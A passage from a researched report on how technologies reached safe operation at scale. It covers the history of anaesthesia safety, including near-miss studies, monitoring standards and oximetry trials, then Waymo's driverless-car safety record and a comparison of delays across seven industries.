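Their most disputed finding concerned muscle relaxants such as curare. These drugs paralyse muscles, which makes abdominal surgery easier but weakens breathing. Anaesthetic deaths were nearly six times as common among patients who received them, and Beecher and Todd suspected that the drugs were toxic in themselves. Cullen (1964), in *Halothane*, recalled a "tremendous emotional reaction", in which some surgeons and anaesthetists banned the drugs. Sixteen leading anaesthetists tried to refute the finding, and Robert Dripps found no added risk in a study of 33,000 cases.

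Doctors eventually traced much of the danger to how they used curare. If the anaesthetist did not reverse the paralysis with a second drug, neostigmine, the patient could stop breathing after the operation. Beecher and Todd had found a real hazard but probably misidentified its cause, which they could not determine by counting deaths.

### Learning from near misses

In 1974 Jeffrey Cooper, a bioengineer at the Massachusetts General Hospital, gave a lecture calling the anaesthesia machine "an accident waiting to happen". A listener suggested studying the problem with a method that the psychologist John Flanagan had used to investigate military flying during the Second World War. Flanagan had asked airmen to describe specific incidents that had gone well or badly. *Looking back on the anesthesia critical incident studies* describes Cooper's use of this method as one of the few pivotal events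 in making anaesthesia safer.

In a study published in 1978, Cooper's team interviewed 47 anaesthetists at one teaching hospital about errors and equipment failures that had harmed a patient or could have done so. They collected 359 preventable incidents, sorted the details into 23 categories, such as the people involved, the equipment and the circumstances, and used a computer to search for patterns.

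Human error was involved in 82% of the incidents, and obvious equipment failure in 14%. Breathing tubes came apart, and anaesthetists changed a gas flow by accident or picked up the wrong syringe. Poor equipment design had made many of these errors more likely, as it had at Three Mile Island. Haste, distraction, inexperience and poor communication also contributed.

The 82% is a share of the preventable incidents that people remembered, not of deaths. Cooper's team excluded any event that might have been unavoidable, and they could not tell what fraction of incidents people had recalled. A year later, the anaesthetist Arthur Keats suggested that error caused only about 10% of anaesthetic deaths, while William Hamilton thought the figure might be closer to 90%.

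Cooper's interviews gave anaesthetists far more to learn from than deaths could. If one anaesthetic in 10,000 is fatal, a doctor who gives 1,000 a year will see about one such death a decade. Each interview yielded nearly eight incidents on average. However, this was a single study at one hospital, whereas aviation had opened a permanent reporting system two years earlier. Some of the study's lessons did not apply elsewhere. At the first hospital, a colleague who took over during an operation often noticed a problem, but early results from a second hospital showed that such handovers caused as many incidents as they uncovered.

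### Lawsuits and monitoring standards

Cooper's findings might have had little effect without a financial crisis. American malpractice claims rose sharply from the mid-1970s, and in 1982 a television programme warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage from anaesthesia. Eichhorn (2020) reports in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* that anaesthetists made up 3% of the medical staff at Harvard's nine teaching hospitals but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts. A participant's letter in PSQH, *CRICO’s Patient Safety Leadership*, describes how an official from the hospitals' insurer urged the heads of anaesthesia to reduce these losses.

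Ellison Pierce, president of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) in 1984, argued that safer anaesthesia would solve both problems. In 1985 Pierce, Cooper and others founded the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, which has since paid for research and publicised hazards. Its first grant, in 1986, supported the use of a realistic mannequin to study how anaesthetists handle emergencies.

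A Harvard committee chaired by Eichhorn also produced mandatory monitoring standards in 1985 and published them the next year. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the committee expected resistance but met none. The ASA adopted similar national standards in October 1986. An anaesthetist now had to stay in the room throughout the operation, which some had not done, and check blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes. An alarm had to sound if the patient became disconnected from the ventilator. Because these were "standards" rather than advice, an anaesthetist who wilfully ignored them and injured a patient was almost certain to lose in court.

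Two new instruments could warn of trouble sooner than an anaesthetist's own senses. A pulse oximeter shines light through a finger and estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. A capnograph measures carbon dioxide in the patient's breath. If an anaesthetist puts the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe, almost no carbon dioxide returns, so the capnograph can reveal the mistake within a few breaths, before the patient runs short of oxygen. In 1986 the American Society of Anesthesiologists encouraged oximetry but did not require it, because many hospitals did not yet have the device. It made oximetry compulsory in 1989 and carbon dioxide monitoring in later years.

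### Did monitoring save lives?

Eichhorn reviewed about a million anaesthetics given to fairly healthy patients at the Harvard hospitals between 1976 and 1988. Anaesthesia alone had caused 11 major accidents, and Eichhorn judged that the new monitoring would have prevented most of them. Only one accident happened after the standards came in.

There were too few accidents to settle the question. Islam and Auerbach note in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety* that the difference was not statistically significant. If operations were spread evenly over the period, about a quarter took place under the standards, so we would expect about three of the 11 accidents to fall in that quarter even if the standards made no difference. One or none would fall in it by chance about one time in five. Eichhorn reports that a later review of more patients found a more than fivefold reduction,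 but that review was also a before-and-after comparison.

New South Wales in Australia set up a committee in 1960 to study anaesthetic deaths, with legal protection for its inquiries. The death rate there fell from about 1 in 5,000 in the 1960s to about 1 in 25,000 by the early 1980s, before pulse oximeters were common. Better training and safer drugs may explain much of that fall. As with American steamboats, safety had started to improve before the reform that later got much of the credit.

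A Danish team led by J. T. Moller ran the largest direct test of oximetry, published in 1993. They randomly assigned 20,802 surgical patients to be monitored with or without an oximeter during the operation and in the recovery room.

| Outcome | With oximeter | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen detected | About 19 times as often | |
| Patients with signs of too little blood reaching the heart | 12 | 26 |
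| Patients with complications after surgery | 10% | 9.4% |
| Deaths in hospital | Equal | Equal |

Staff using pulse oximeters found many more problems and often gave extra oxygen in response, but patients did no better overall. Most of the anaesthetists still said they felt more secure with the device. Cochrane's *Does monitoring oxygen level with a pulse oximeter during and after surgery* reviewed five trials with 22,992 patients and found no evidence that oximetry improved outcomes.

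The trials are good evidence that oximetry does not greatly reduce ordinary complications, which were common enough for a large reduction to be detected. They are much weaker evidence about deaths from anaesthesia. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, each half of the Danish trial would have had about one such death, so even a perfect device could have prevented only one. A trial would need about 940,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of that rate. *Peri-operative pulse oximetry in low-income countries* likewise concludes that no trial has been large enough to detect an effect on deaths.

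Defenders of monitoring also point out that the Danish trial tested one device, while the standards were mainly meant to make anaesthetists pay constant attention. Eichhorn considers a trial of all the standards unethical, because the comparison group would have to go without monitoring. Insurance records also suggest that monitoring addressed the right problem. In *Adverse respiratory events in anesthesia* (1990), breathing problems accounted for 522 of 1,541 malpractice claims, and reviewers thought better monitoring could have prevented 72% of the resulting injuries. *Role of monitoring devices in prevention of anesthetic mishaps* concluded that oximetry and carbon dioxide monitoring together might have prevented 93% of the mishaps that reviewers considered preventable. But the reviewers knew how each case had ended, and hindsight makes accidents look easier to prevent.

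Eichhorn relies most on insurance premiums, which fell by 66% for Harvard's anaesthetists between 1986 and 1991. Insurers had no reason to undercharge, so claims had probably become rarer or cheaper. The premiums cannot show whether this was due to oximeters, closer attention, better training or something else.

The effect of a single measure is sometimes obvious. Certain anaesthetics can trigger malignant hyperthermia, a dangerous overheating of the body, in susceptible people. About 80% of patients who developed it died until doctors began using the drug dantrolene, after which deaths became very rare. The effect of monitoring is much harder to isolate because monitoring acts on many kinds of accident, each already uncommon. It is cheap, carries little risk and gives earlier warning of known causes of death. These are good reasons to require it, even though nobody has measured how many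 lives it saves.

### How safe anaesthesia is now

In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine reported that anaesthetic deaths had fallen from 2 in 10,000 in the 1980s to between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 300,000. The anaesthetist Robert Lagasse searched for the basis of this claim and found only one study with a similar rate, 1 in 200,200, which matches five deaths in Eichhorn's million cases. That rate includes only deaths of fairly healthy patients during surgery caused by anaesthesia alone, so it cannot be compared with a rate for all patients. In the two hospital groups Lagasse studied, errors by anaesthetists contributed to 14 deaths in 184,472 anaesthetics, or about 1 in 13,000.

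| Place and period | Deaths linked to anaesthesia |
|---|---|
| Mostly German hospitals, 1890s | 1 in 2,600 |
| Ten American university hospitals, 1948–52 | 1 in 1,560 |
| New South Wales, 1960s | 1 in 5,000 |
| New South Wales, early 1980s | 1 in 25,000 |
| Two American hospital groups, 1992–99 | 1 in 13,000 |
| Australia and New Zealand, about 2010 | 1 in 50,000 |
| Brazil, 1990–2020 | 1 in 15,000 |
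| Two hospitals in Butembo, Democratic Republic of the Congo | 1 in 24 |

Definitions differ so much that only large differences between rows are meaningful. *Perioperative and Anesthesia-Related Mortality* finds that most recent studies report fewer than 1 death in 10,000, a half to a third of the 1980s rate. French national surveys suggest a steeper fall, about tenfold between 1978–82 and 1999. Some of the old errors persist. *The Anesthesia Patient Foundation at 40 Years* (Eichhorn, 2025) reviewed forty years of the safety foundation's newsletter and found that medication mistakes, including swapped syringes, were probably the most prominent recurring problem.

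### Where the gap is still open

In Butembo, 83 patients, or 9%, died after surgery under general anaesthesia. *General anaesthesia related mortality in a limited resource settings region* links anaesthesia directly or indirectly to 38 of these deaths. The study was small and defined anaesthesia-related deaths broadly, but no plausible adjustment would bring the rate close to Australia's. Deaths fell as staff gained experience and the hospitals hired qualified anaesthetic nurses, although the buildings and equipment hardly changed.

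Other evidence shows a less stark contrast between developed and developing countries. *Perioperative and anesthesia-related cardiac arrest and mortality rates in Brazil* reports a rate close to Lagasse's American one. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Mortality and cardiac arrest rates of emergency surgery*, found no significant difference in deaths between the two groups of countries. But emergency patients often die of the injury or illness that brought them to hospital, which can hide differences in anaesthetic care. Hospitals that publish studies may also provide better care than others.

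The knowledge needed to make anaesthesia safer has been public for decades. The world federation of anaesthetists' societies adopted international safety standards in 1992, and since 2004 it has worked to supply oximeters to hospitals that lack them. Cochrane suggests that oximeters may help more in places where care is weaker than in the rich countries where the trials were run. *Adoption, Impact, and Economic Considerations of Pulse Oximetry and Oxygen Systems* reports that African hospitals without oximeters missed episodes of low oxygen. But it also reports that about 95% of deaths in a large African study came after the operation. An oximeter in the operating theatre cannot prevent those deaths if nobody watches the patient on the ward. In Togo, the anaesthetist Aboudoul-Fataou Maman responded to high death rates with recovery rooms, checks before surgery and training for nurses.

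### The four dates

| | Rich countries | Poorest countries |
|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 1846 | 1846 |
| First routine public use | 1847 | Varies |
| First effective safety institution | 1985–86 in the United States; perhaps 1960 in New South Wales | International standards from 1992, which many hospitals cannot meet |
| Accident rate down to a tenth | Between the 1980s and about 2010 | Not reached in places such as Butembo |

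The last row gives a range because the result depends on which early rate is used as the baseline. By the early 1980s, the rate in New South Wales had fallen below a tenth of Beecher and Todd's American rate, but Australia's rate did not fall to a tenth of the 1960s New South Wales rate until about 2010. The gap was therefore roughly 140 to 165 years, and most of the measured improvement came in the last sixty.

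Nineteenth-century death rates are a poor baseline for measuring later improvement, because nobody recorded deaths reliably and patients mostly had short operations. The 1871 rate for ether, 1 in 23,704, is almost the same as the rate for all anaesthetics in New South Wales in the early 1980s. By then, anaesthetists were keeping patients alive through hours of surgery that no surgeon would have attempted in 1871.

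## Driverless cars: from desert races to public service

Driverless cars are the only one of the seven technologies in which AI itself has had to go from working demonstration to safe operation at scale. In March 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert. No entrant finished, and the best covered a little over seven miles. Five vehicles completed a similar course in October 2005, and in 2007 six finished a race through a mock town with other traffic. Google recruited several engineers from these races and in 2009 began its own project, which became the company Waymo in 2016.

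Driverless cars took longer to arrive than the industry expected. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis on the road by 2020. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in October 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

Two of its competitors had serious accidents. On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was wheeling a bicycle across a road at night. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her and discarded its record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. They had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking and relied on the test driver, who was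 looking at a phone. Uber's cars had driven roughly 3 million miles by then. At the average death rate on American roads, the chance of a death in that distance would have been about one in 30.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's first accounts left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks after the crash, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Engineers could correct the software quickly, but Cruise's incomplete reporting had interrupted the process of learning from the accident.

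### Releasing the cars in stages

Waymo expanded in small steps. At first, trained drivers sat ready to take over. Their interventions gave engineers near misses to study. By 2016, the drivers had prevented 13 accidents that Google's cars would have caused, according to Fortune (2016). Waymo began carrying selected families near Phoenix in 2017 and removed the driver from some cars later that year. After opening to the public there, it went through similar steps in San Francisco, Los Angeles and other cities.

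The cars operate only within set service areas, and Quartz (2026) reports that they use only roads Waymo has mapped in advance. This limits how many unfamiliar conditions they meet at once. When the software has low confidence in its interpretation of a scene, it can send a question to a remote assistant, who provides information while the car continues to drive itself. Waymo owns the fleet, so it can recall cars by installing new software without waiting for owners to visit a dealer.

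Waymo's driverless service grew slowly at first and then very fast. It took until early 2023 to complete its first million miles without a driver. Those miles included two collisions serious enough to report to the police, according to Waymo (2023). eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. The fleet passed 100 million driverless miles in July 2025 and reached 271.3 million by the end of June 2026.

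### The mileage calculation

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. They started from the 2013 American traffic death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

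That is the easiest case, because it assumes that nobody dies. The distance grows quickly for more demanding questions and shrinks for more common accidents.

| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
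| Rate 20% better than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. They recommended pilot studies and rules that regulators would revise as evidence came in. Waymo's fleet is now much larger than they assumed. At 4 million miles a week, it can drive 275 million miles in about 16 months. But it drives those miles in public service, so the public bears the risk while the evidence accumulates.

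### Ways to shorten the wait

Simulation lets developers test dangerous situations without waiting for them to happen on the road. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulated sensors and road users behaving like real ones. Testing on human crashes also cannot reveal mistakes that only a machine would make, such as when a Cruise car tried to pull over with a person underneath it.

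A second approach is to count less severe crashes, which are common enough to compare after a few million miles. It assumes that a system that reduces injuries will reduce deaths by a similar proportion. That is plausible for driverless cars that keep to the speed limit, since speeding and drunk driving contribute to many fatal crashes. But minor and fatal accidents can have different causes, as they did at BP's Texas City refinery, which had a low rate of minor injuries before its fatal explosion.

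Insurance claims offer a measure that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among human drivers generally. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with drivers of recent cars with modern safety features. The comparison assumes that people are as likely to claim against a robotaxi company as against another driver, and that claims that are slow to develop will not change the result. NAMIC, an American insurers' association, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs, according to Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*.

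### What 271 million miles show

Waymo publishes its crashes and mileage and compares them with police-reported crashes in the same areas. Its benchmark for human drivers covers passenger vehicles on all roads except freeways and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. The table gives approximate crash counts implied by the crash reductions Waymo has published for the period to June 2026. The intervals treat the human crash rate as exact, so they are slightly too narrow.

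| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance, so the main doubts are about the comparison itself. Waymo adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers upward because an estimated 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, so the comparison estimates the effect of replacing average driving and does not show that Waymo is safer than a careful driver in a new car.

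The choice of city matters even more. Waymo's own injury rate is similar everywhere, but the human rates differ more than threefold.

| City | Waymo: injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

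The improvement also varies by type of crash. There were 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than expected and 93% fewer involving pedestrians, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes. A driverless car has less control over whether the driver behind hits it than over whether it hits the vehicle in front.

The main outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent per mile, a reduction close to Waymo's own figure. In San Francisco, the reduction in all police-reportable crashes was only 35%. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but Collision Repair Mag notes that the researchers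 had only about 555,000 Waymo miles of data there.

IIHS chose its own method but relied on Waymo for mileage and crash descriptions. The researchers read each description to judge whether a human driver would have reported the crash. Their study, *Rise of the machines*, concludes that this method is unsustainable as fleets grow. Crash descriptions can also be misleading. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to classify crash reports from all American operators. Damage records showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the companies' written accounts.

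Jang also examined whether empty cars bias the comparison. About half of driverless crashes involve an empty car, which has nobody inside to injure. Among fairly severe crashes, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. Leaving out empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which accounts for about 42% of the difference. Some of Waymo's reduction in injuries may therefore come from driving without passengers, but most of it probably does not, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that opened an airbag fell by the same proportion.

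### Deaths are still too few to compare

Waymo has almost reached 275 million miles, but that distance is enough only if nobody has died. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). In both cases another car started the collision, but the human death rate also includes people killed by someone else's driving.

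At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles. With one death on record, Waymo would need about 435 million miles to show a rate no higher than the human one, and with two it would need about 580 million. These targets are approximate because the national rate includes rural roads and freeways, and counts a fatal two-car crash once rather than once for each car.

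Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths. Its record is strong evidence of fewer serious injuries than with human drivers in the places where it operates. It probably means fewer deaths too, but that conclusion depends on the link between serious injuries and fatal ones. If deaths remain rare, a few hundred million more miles could show whether its death rate is lower than that of human drivers, though measuring the rate precisely would take billions of miles.

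### Faults that appeared in wide service

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car slowed for a stopped school bus and then drove past while the bus still had its stop arm out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, traces the fault to a software release a month earlier. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, and this made an older feature dangerous. That feature was meant to keep the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, but after the release it sometimes treated a waiting car as blocking the school bus and needing to move on.

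NHTSA opened an investigation in October. Because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week, the agency reasoned that similar earlier incidents were likely. Waymo installed a correction in all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November, 56 days after the first known incident, and filed a formal recall in December. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. According to The Robot Report, Austin's school district had recorded 19 illegal passes of school buses, five of them after Waymo said it had fixed the problem. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, but the company refused.

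In another incident, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past while students were boarding. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records that five other vehicles also passed the bus. Remote assistance kept the software from acting alone when it was uncertain, but also introduced human error.

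In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This does not prove that the update failed, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, while the corrected version had been running for almost a year in a growing fleet. The total could rise even if each car passed stopped buses less often. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). To judge the repair, regulators need the number of incidents per encounter with a stopped bus, which neither NHTSA nor Waymo has published.

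A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 disabled traffic lights across much of the city, and many Waymo cars sent requests to remote assistants to confirm what to do. The requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, so cars stopped in the road and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. California regulators said they were looking into it. Stopping usually reduces the danger when a car cannot determine what to do, but hundreds of cars stopping at once can block streets across a city. Like the AT&T switches in 1990, the cars had worked well individually but failed when one disturbance affected many of them together.

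Waymo has responded to other faults by narrowing the conditions in which it operates. On 20 April 2026 an empty car drove into a flooded road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The company added weather restrictions and updated its maps that day, while engineers worked on a permanent fix (Fox Business, *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*). In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars that might enter closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). According to NHTSA's recall notice, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had a remedy. The main practical advantage of releasing a system in stages is that the operator can go back a step without closing the whole service.

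### How far the case carries over to general-purpose AI

Developers frequently update both driving software and general-purpose AI models, and the school bus fault shows how improving one skill can make another worse. Waymo's safety figures combine many software versions because the record of any single version would be too short for a useful comparison. When developers replace a general-purpose model every few months, each model's record is also too short.

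Risk is harder to measure for general-purpose AI than for driverless cars. A mile is a reasonable unit of exposure for a car, and police records provide a benchmark for human drivers. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 reported incidents per million miles for driverless cars, using mileage that companies had filed with California. Even that rate is rough, because the incidents came from several jurisdictions and the mileage only from California. A general-purpose model may write software, give medical advice and operate other programs on the same day, and no single unit of exposure fits all three.

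The case for early release is also easier to make for cars. Waymo cites a RAND model in which introducing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This argument works because driving already kills tens of thousands of Americans a year, and each robotaxi trip can replace one driven by a person. Some uses of AI also replace a risky human activity, but others create a new capability, so there is no existing death rate to improve on.

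Waymo also has more control over its cars than some AI developers have over their models. It owns every car, knows where each one is and can keep them off a type of road within hours. An AI company can change or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall copies that users have downloaded. Road users also seldom try to make a car fail, while some users of AI models look for ways around the safeguards. Waymo's record is therefore encouraging evidence that a learned system can become safe at a defined task, but weak evidence about a model that anyone can use for almost anything.

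### The four dates

| | Driverless cars |
|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 2005 in the desert; 2007 in staged traffic |
| First routine public use | 2020, in part of the Phoenix area |
| First effective safety institution | 2021–23 |
| Accident rate down to a tenth | Not shown |

The first date could be 1986 if Karpathy is right to count the Carnegie Mellon truck. The third covers NHTSA's 2021 order requiring companies to report their crashes, which made the outside studies possible, and California's 2023 suspension of Cruise's permits.

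The one-tenth mark compares a technology with its own early record, and by that standard Waymo's safety has changed little, although its rate of serious crashes is about a twentieth of the human benchmark. Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers after 7.1 million driverless miles and 82% fewer after 271 million. Much of the improvement probably came earlier, when test drivers were still in the cars to prevent the worst mistakes.

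## How long each industry took, and what set the length

Of the seven technologies, the polio vaccine went from working demonstration to safe operation at scale fastest, in about three years. Anaesthesia took roughly 140 to 165 years. Nuclear power, chemical plants and driverless cars have not yet shown a tenfold fall in their accident rates, so by that measure they have not reached safe operation at scale. Boilers have two rows in the table because American factories took much longer than steamboats to make the same improvement.

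| Technology | First demonstration | Routine public use | Effective safety institution | Rate down to a tenth | Early accident rate | Late accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western steamboats | 1800–04 | 1810s | 1852 | 1853 | 54 explosions per billion person-miles (1825–30) | 1.8 (1856–60) |
| American land boilers | 1800–04 | Before 1850 | 1866 | 1905–70 | 4.6 deaths a year per million people (1905) | 0.05 (1992–2001) |
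| Jet airliners | 1949 | 1952 | 1926, before jets | 1970s | Over 35 fatal accidents per million departures (1959) | 0.09 (2025) |
| American nuclear power | 1942 | 1957–60 | 1979 | Not yet demonstrable | One serious accident in the first 400 or so reactor-years | None in the next 4,500 |
| Chemical plants | 1909 | 1913 | 1970s–1992 | Not shown | No record | One major accident a year per 400 European sites |
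| Salk's polio vaccine | 1952 | 1955 | 1955 | End of 1955 | 3 people paralysed per 100,000 vaccinated (spring 1955) | No known cases (rest of 1955) |
| Anaesthesia, rich countries | 1846 | 1847 | 1985–86 | 1980s–2010 | 1 death in 1,560 (1948–52) | 1 in 50,000 (about 2010) |
| Driverless cars (Waymo) | 2005–07 | 2020 | 2021–23 | Not shown | 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers (first 7.1 million miles) | 82% fewer (271 million miles) |

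The units and definitions differ from row to row, so the rates show how far each technology improved and not which is the safest.

### How firm the intervals are

Only the polio vaccine and the western steamboats have fairly reliable start and end dates. The vaccine took three years and the steamboats about fifty. The lengths for the other industries depend on what one counts. Jets took about 25 years if the starting accident rate is the 1959 rate, but only ten if it is the rate for the first Comets. Estimates for American land boilers range from 100 to 170 years because nobody published a continuous series of deaths. The interval for driverless cars is 19 years longer if it starts with the Carnegie Mellon truck of 1986.

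Nuclear power, chemical plants and driverless cars have no end date. American reactors have had too few accidents to prove a tenfold fall in their accident rate. Chemical companies never kept a consistent count of accidents. Waymo's public service began with a low crash rate, which left less room to improve.

The wait for a first effective safety institution is easier to measure, because it does not require accident statistics. It was 50 years or more for boilers and about 140 for anaesthesia in the United States, both of which began before 1900. Of the four technologies that began after 1940, jets had such an institution from the start, and the other three got one after three to 37 years. Later industries could borrow from earlier ones, as jets did from propeller aircraft, and the vaccine's makers already worked under a federal law of 1902. But the length of the wait depends on which institutions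 are judged effective. If the Atomic Energy Commission's licensing counts, the wait for nuclear power falls from 37 years to about 12.

### Unknown causes, unused remedies and weak enforcement

The delay before safe operation can have three parts. At first nobody knows why the accidents happen. Later someone knows the cause and a remedy, but most operators do not use it. Even after a law requires the remedy, inspectors may not enforce that law. The dates below are approximate.

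| Hazard | Cause unknown | Remedy known but little used | Remedy required but poorly enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | Until 1836 | 1836–38 | 1838–52 |
| American factory boilers | Until 1836 | 1836–1908, and later outside Massachusetts | Unclear |
| Chloroform's higher death rate | Until about 1871 | 1871 to well into the twentieth century | No rule |
| Fatigue in the Comet's cabin | 1952–54 | None | None |
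| Misleading water level in reactors | Until 1977 | 1977–79 | None |
| Live polio virus in vaccine | April–May 1955 | None | None |
| SV40 in vaccine | 1955–60 | 1960–63 | None |

Most of the time in the longest delays passed after someone had understood the problem. The Franklin Institute finished its boiler experiments 32 years after Trevithick ran his locomotive, but Massachusetts did not adopt strict rules for factory boilers until 72 years after that.

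The period of ignorance looks shorter in hindsight than it was. In 1836 a few engineers in Philadelphia knew why boilers burst, but a jury in Leicester still did not know thirty years later. Part of the time in the middle column was also spent waiting for practical equipment. Inspectors could not see fine cracks before the 1940s, and hospitals could not buy a practical pulse oximeter until about 1980.

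Even closely regulated operators do not always adopt a known improvement. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, note that British Airways recommended a change to the Concorde's water deflector in 1995. Air France had not made the change when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000. Investigators blamed debris from a burst tyre, so the change might not have saved that aircraft. Still, the two airlines had responded differently to the same hazard.

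### What the short delays had in common

Six features could explain why some delays were shorter: how soon harm appears, whether investigators can trace it, who pays, whether one body can stop use, how standard the design is, and how fast the technology changes. Seven technologies are too few to separate the effects of these features, but they are enough to show where each explanation fails.

The polio vaccine gives the best test of whether problems are found faster when harm appears sooner, because it carried two contaminants at once. Officials learned of the live polio virus within two weeks of the licence, while researchers took five years to find SV40. Both involved the same manufacturers, regulators and patients, so the difference in timing is probably largely due to the difference in symptoms. Prompt harm makes fast learning possible, but people still have to act on what they learn,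 and land boilers took a century or more to become safe even though their explosions were obvious.

They also have to connect the harm to a cause. Batch numbers made this possible for the vaccine, as did wreckage and later flight recorders for aircraft. The cause remained uncertain for more than a third of the boiler explosions that Marten recorded. Deaths from anaesthesia were hard to tell apart from deaths due to surgery or disease, which is partly why the argument about curare lasted for years. Finding the cause is of little use, however, if the person who finds it is the only one who knows. Engineers had correctly explained a fault at Davis-Besse more than a year before the same fault destroyed the reactor at Three Mile Island.

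Financial pressure had a less straightforward effect. It worked better when somebody pooled the losses of many operators and could see the overall accident rate. Individual operators saw few accidents, or none, and could easily believe that the danger was small, even when their own lives were at risk. The engineer who co-owned T2 died in its explosion, and steamboat engineers worked next to their boilers. By contrast, the Harvard hospitals' insurer noticed that anaesthetists accounted for a disproportionate share of payouts, and American reactor owners share the cost of a large accident. British boiler insurers also pooled losses, but they covered only a minority of boilers.

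Regulators who can halt the use of a technology can limit harm while investigators look for the cause. The Surgeon General could suspend polio vaccination nationally, whereas no official could make Victorian surgeons give up chloroform. But regulators may hesitate to use this power, as they did between the first and second crashes of both the Comet and the 737 MAX. Nor did the power to refuse a reactor licence, which the Atomic Energy Commission had from the beginning, ensure that operators were well trained.

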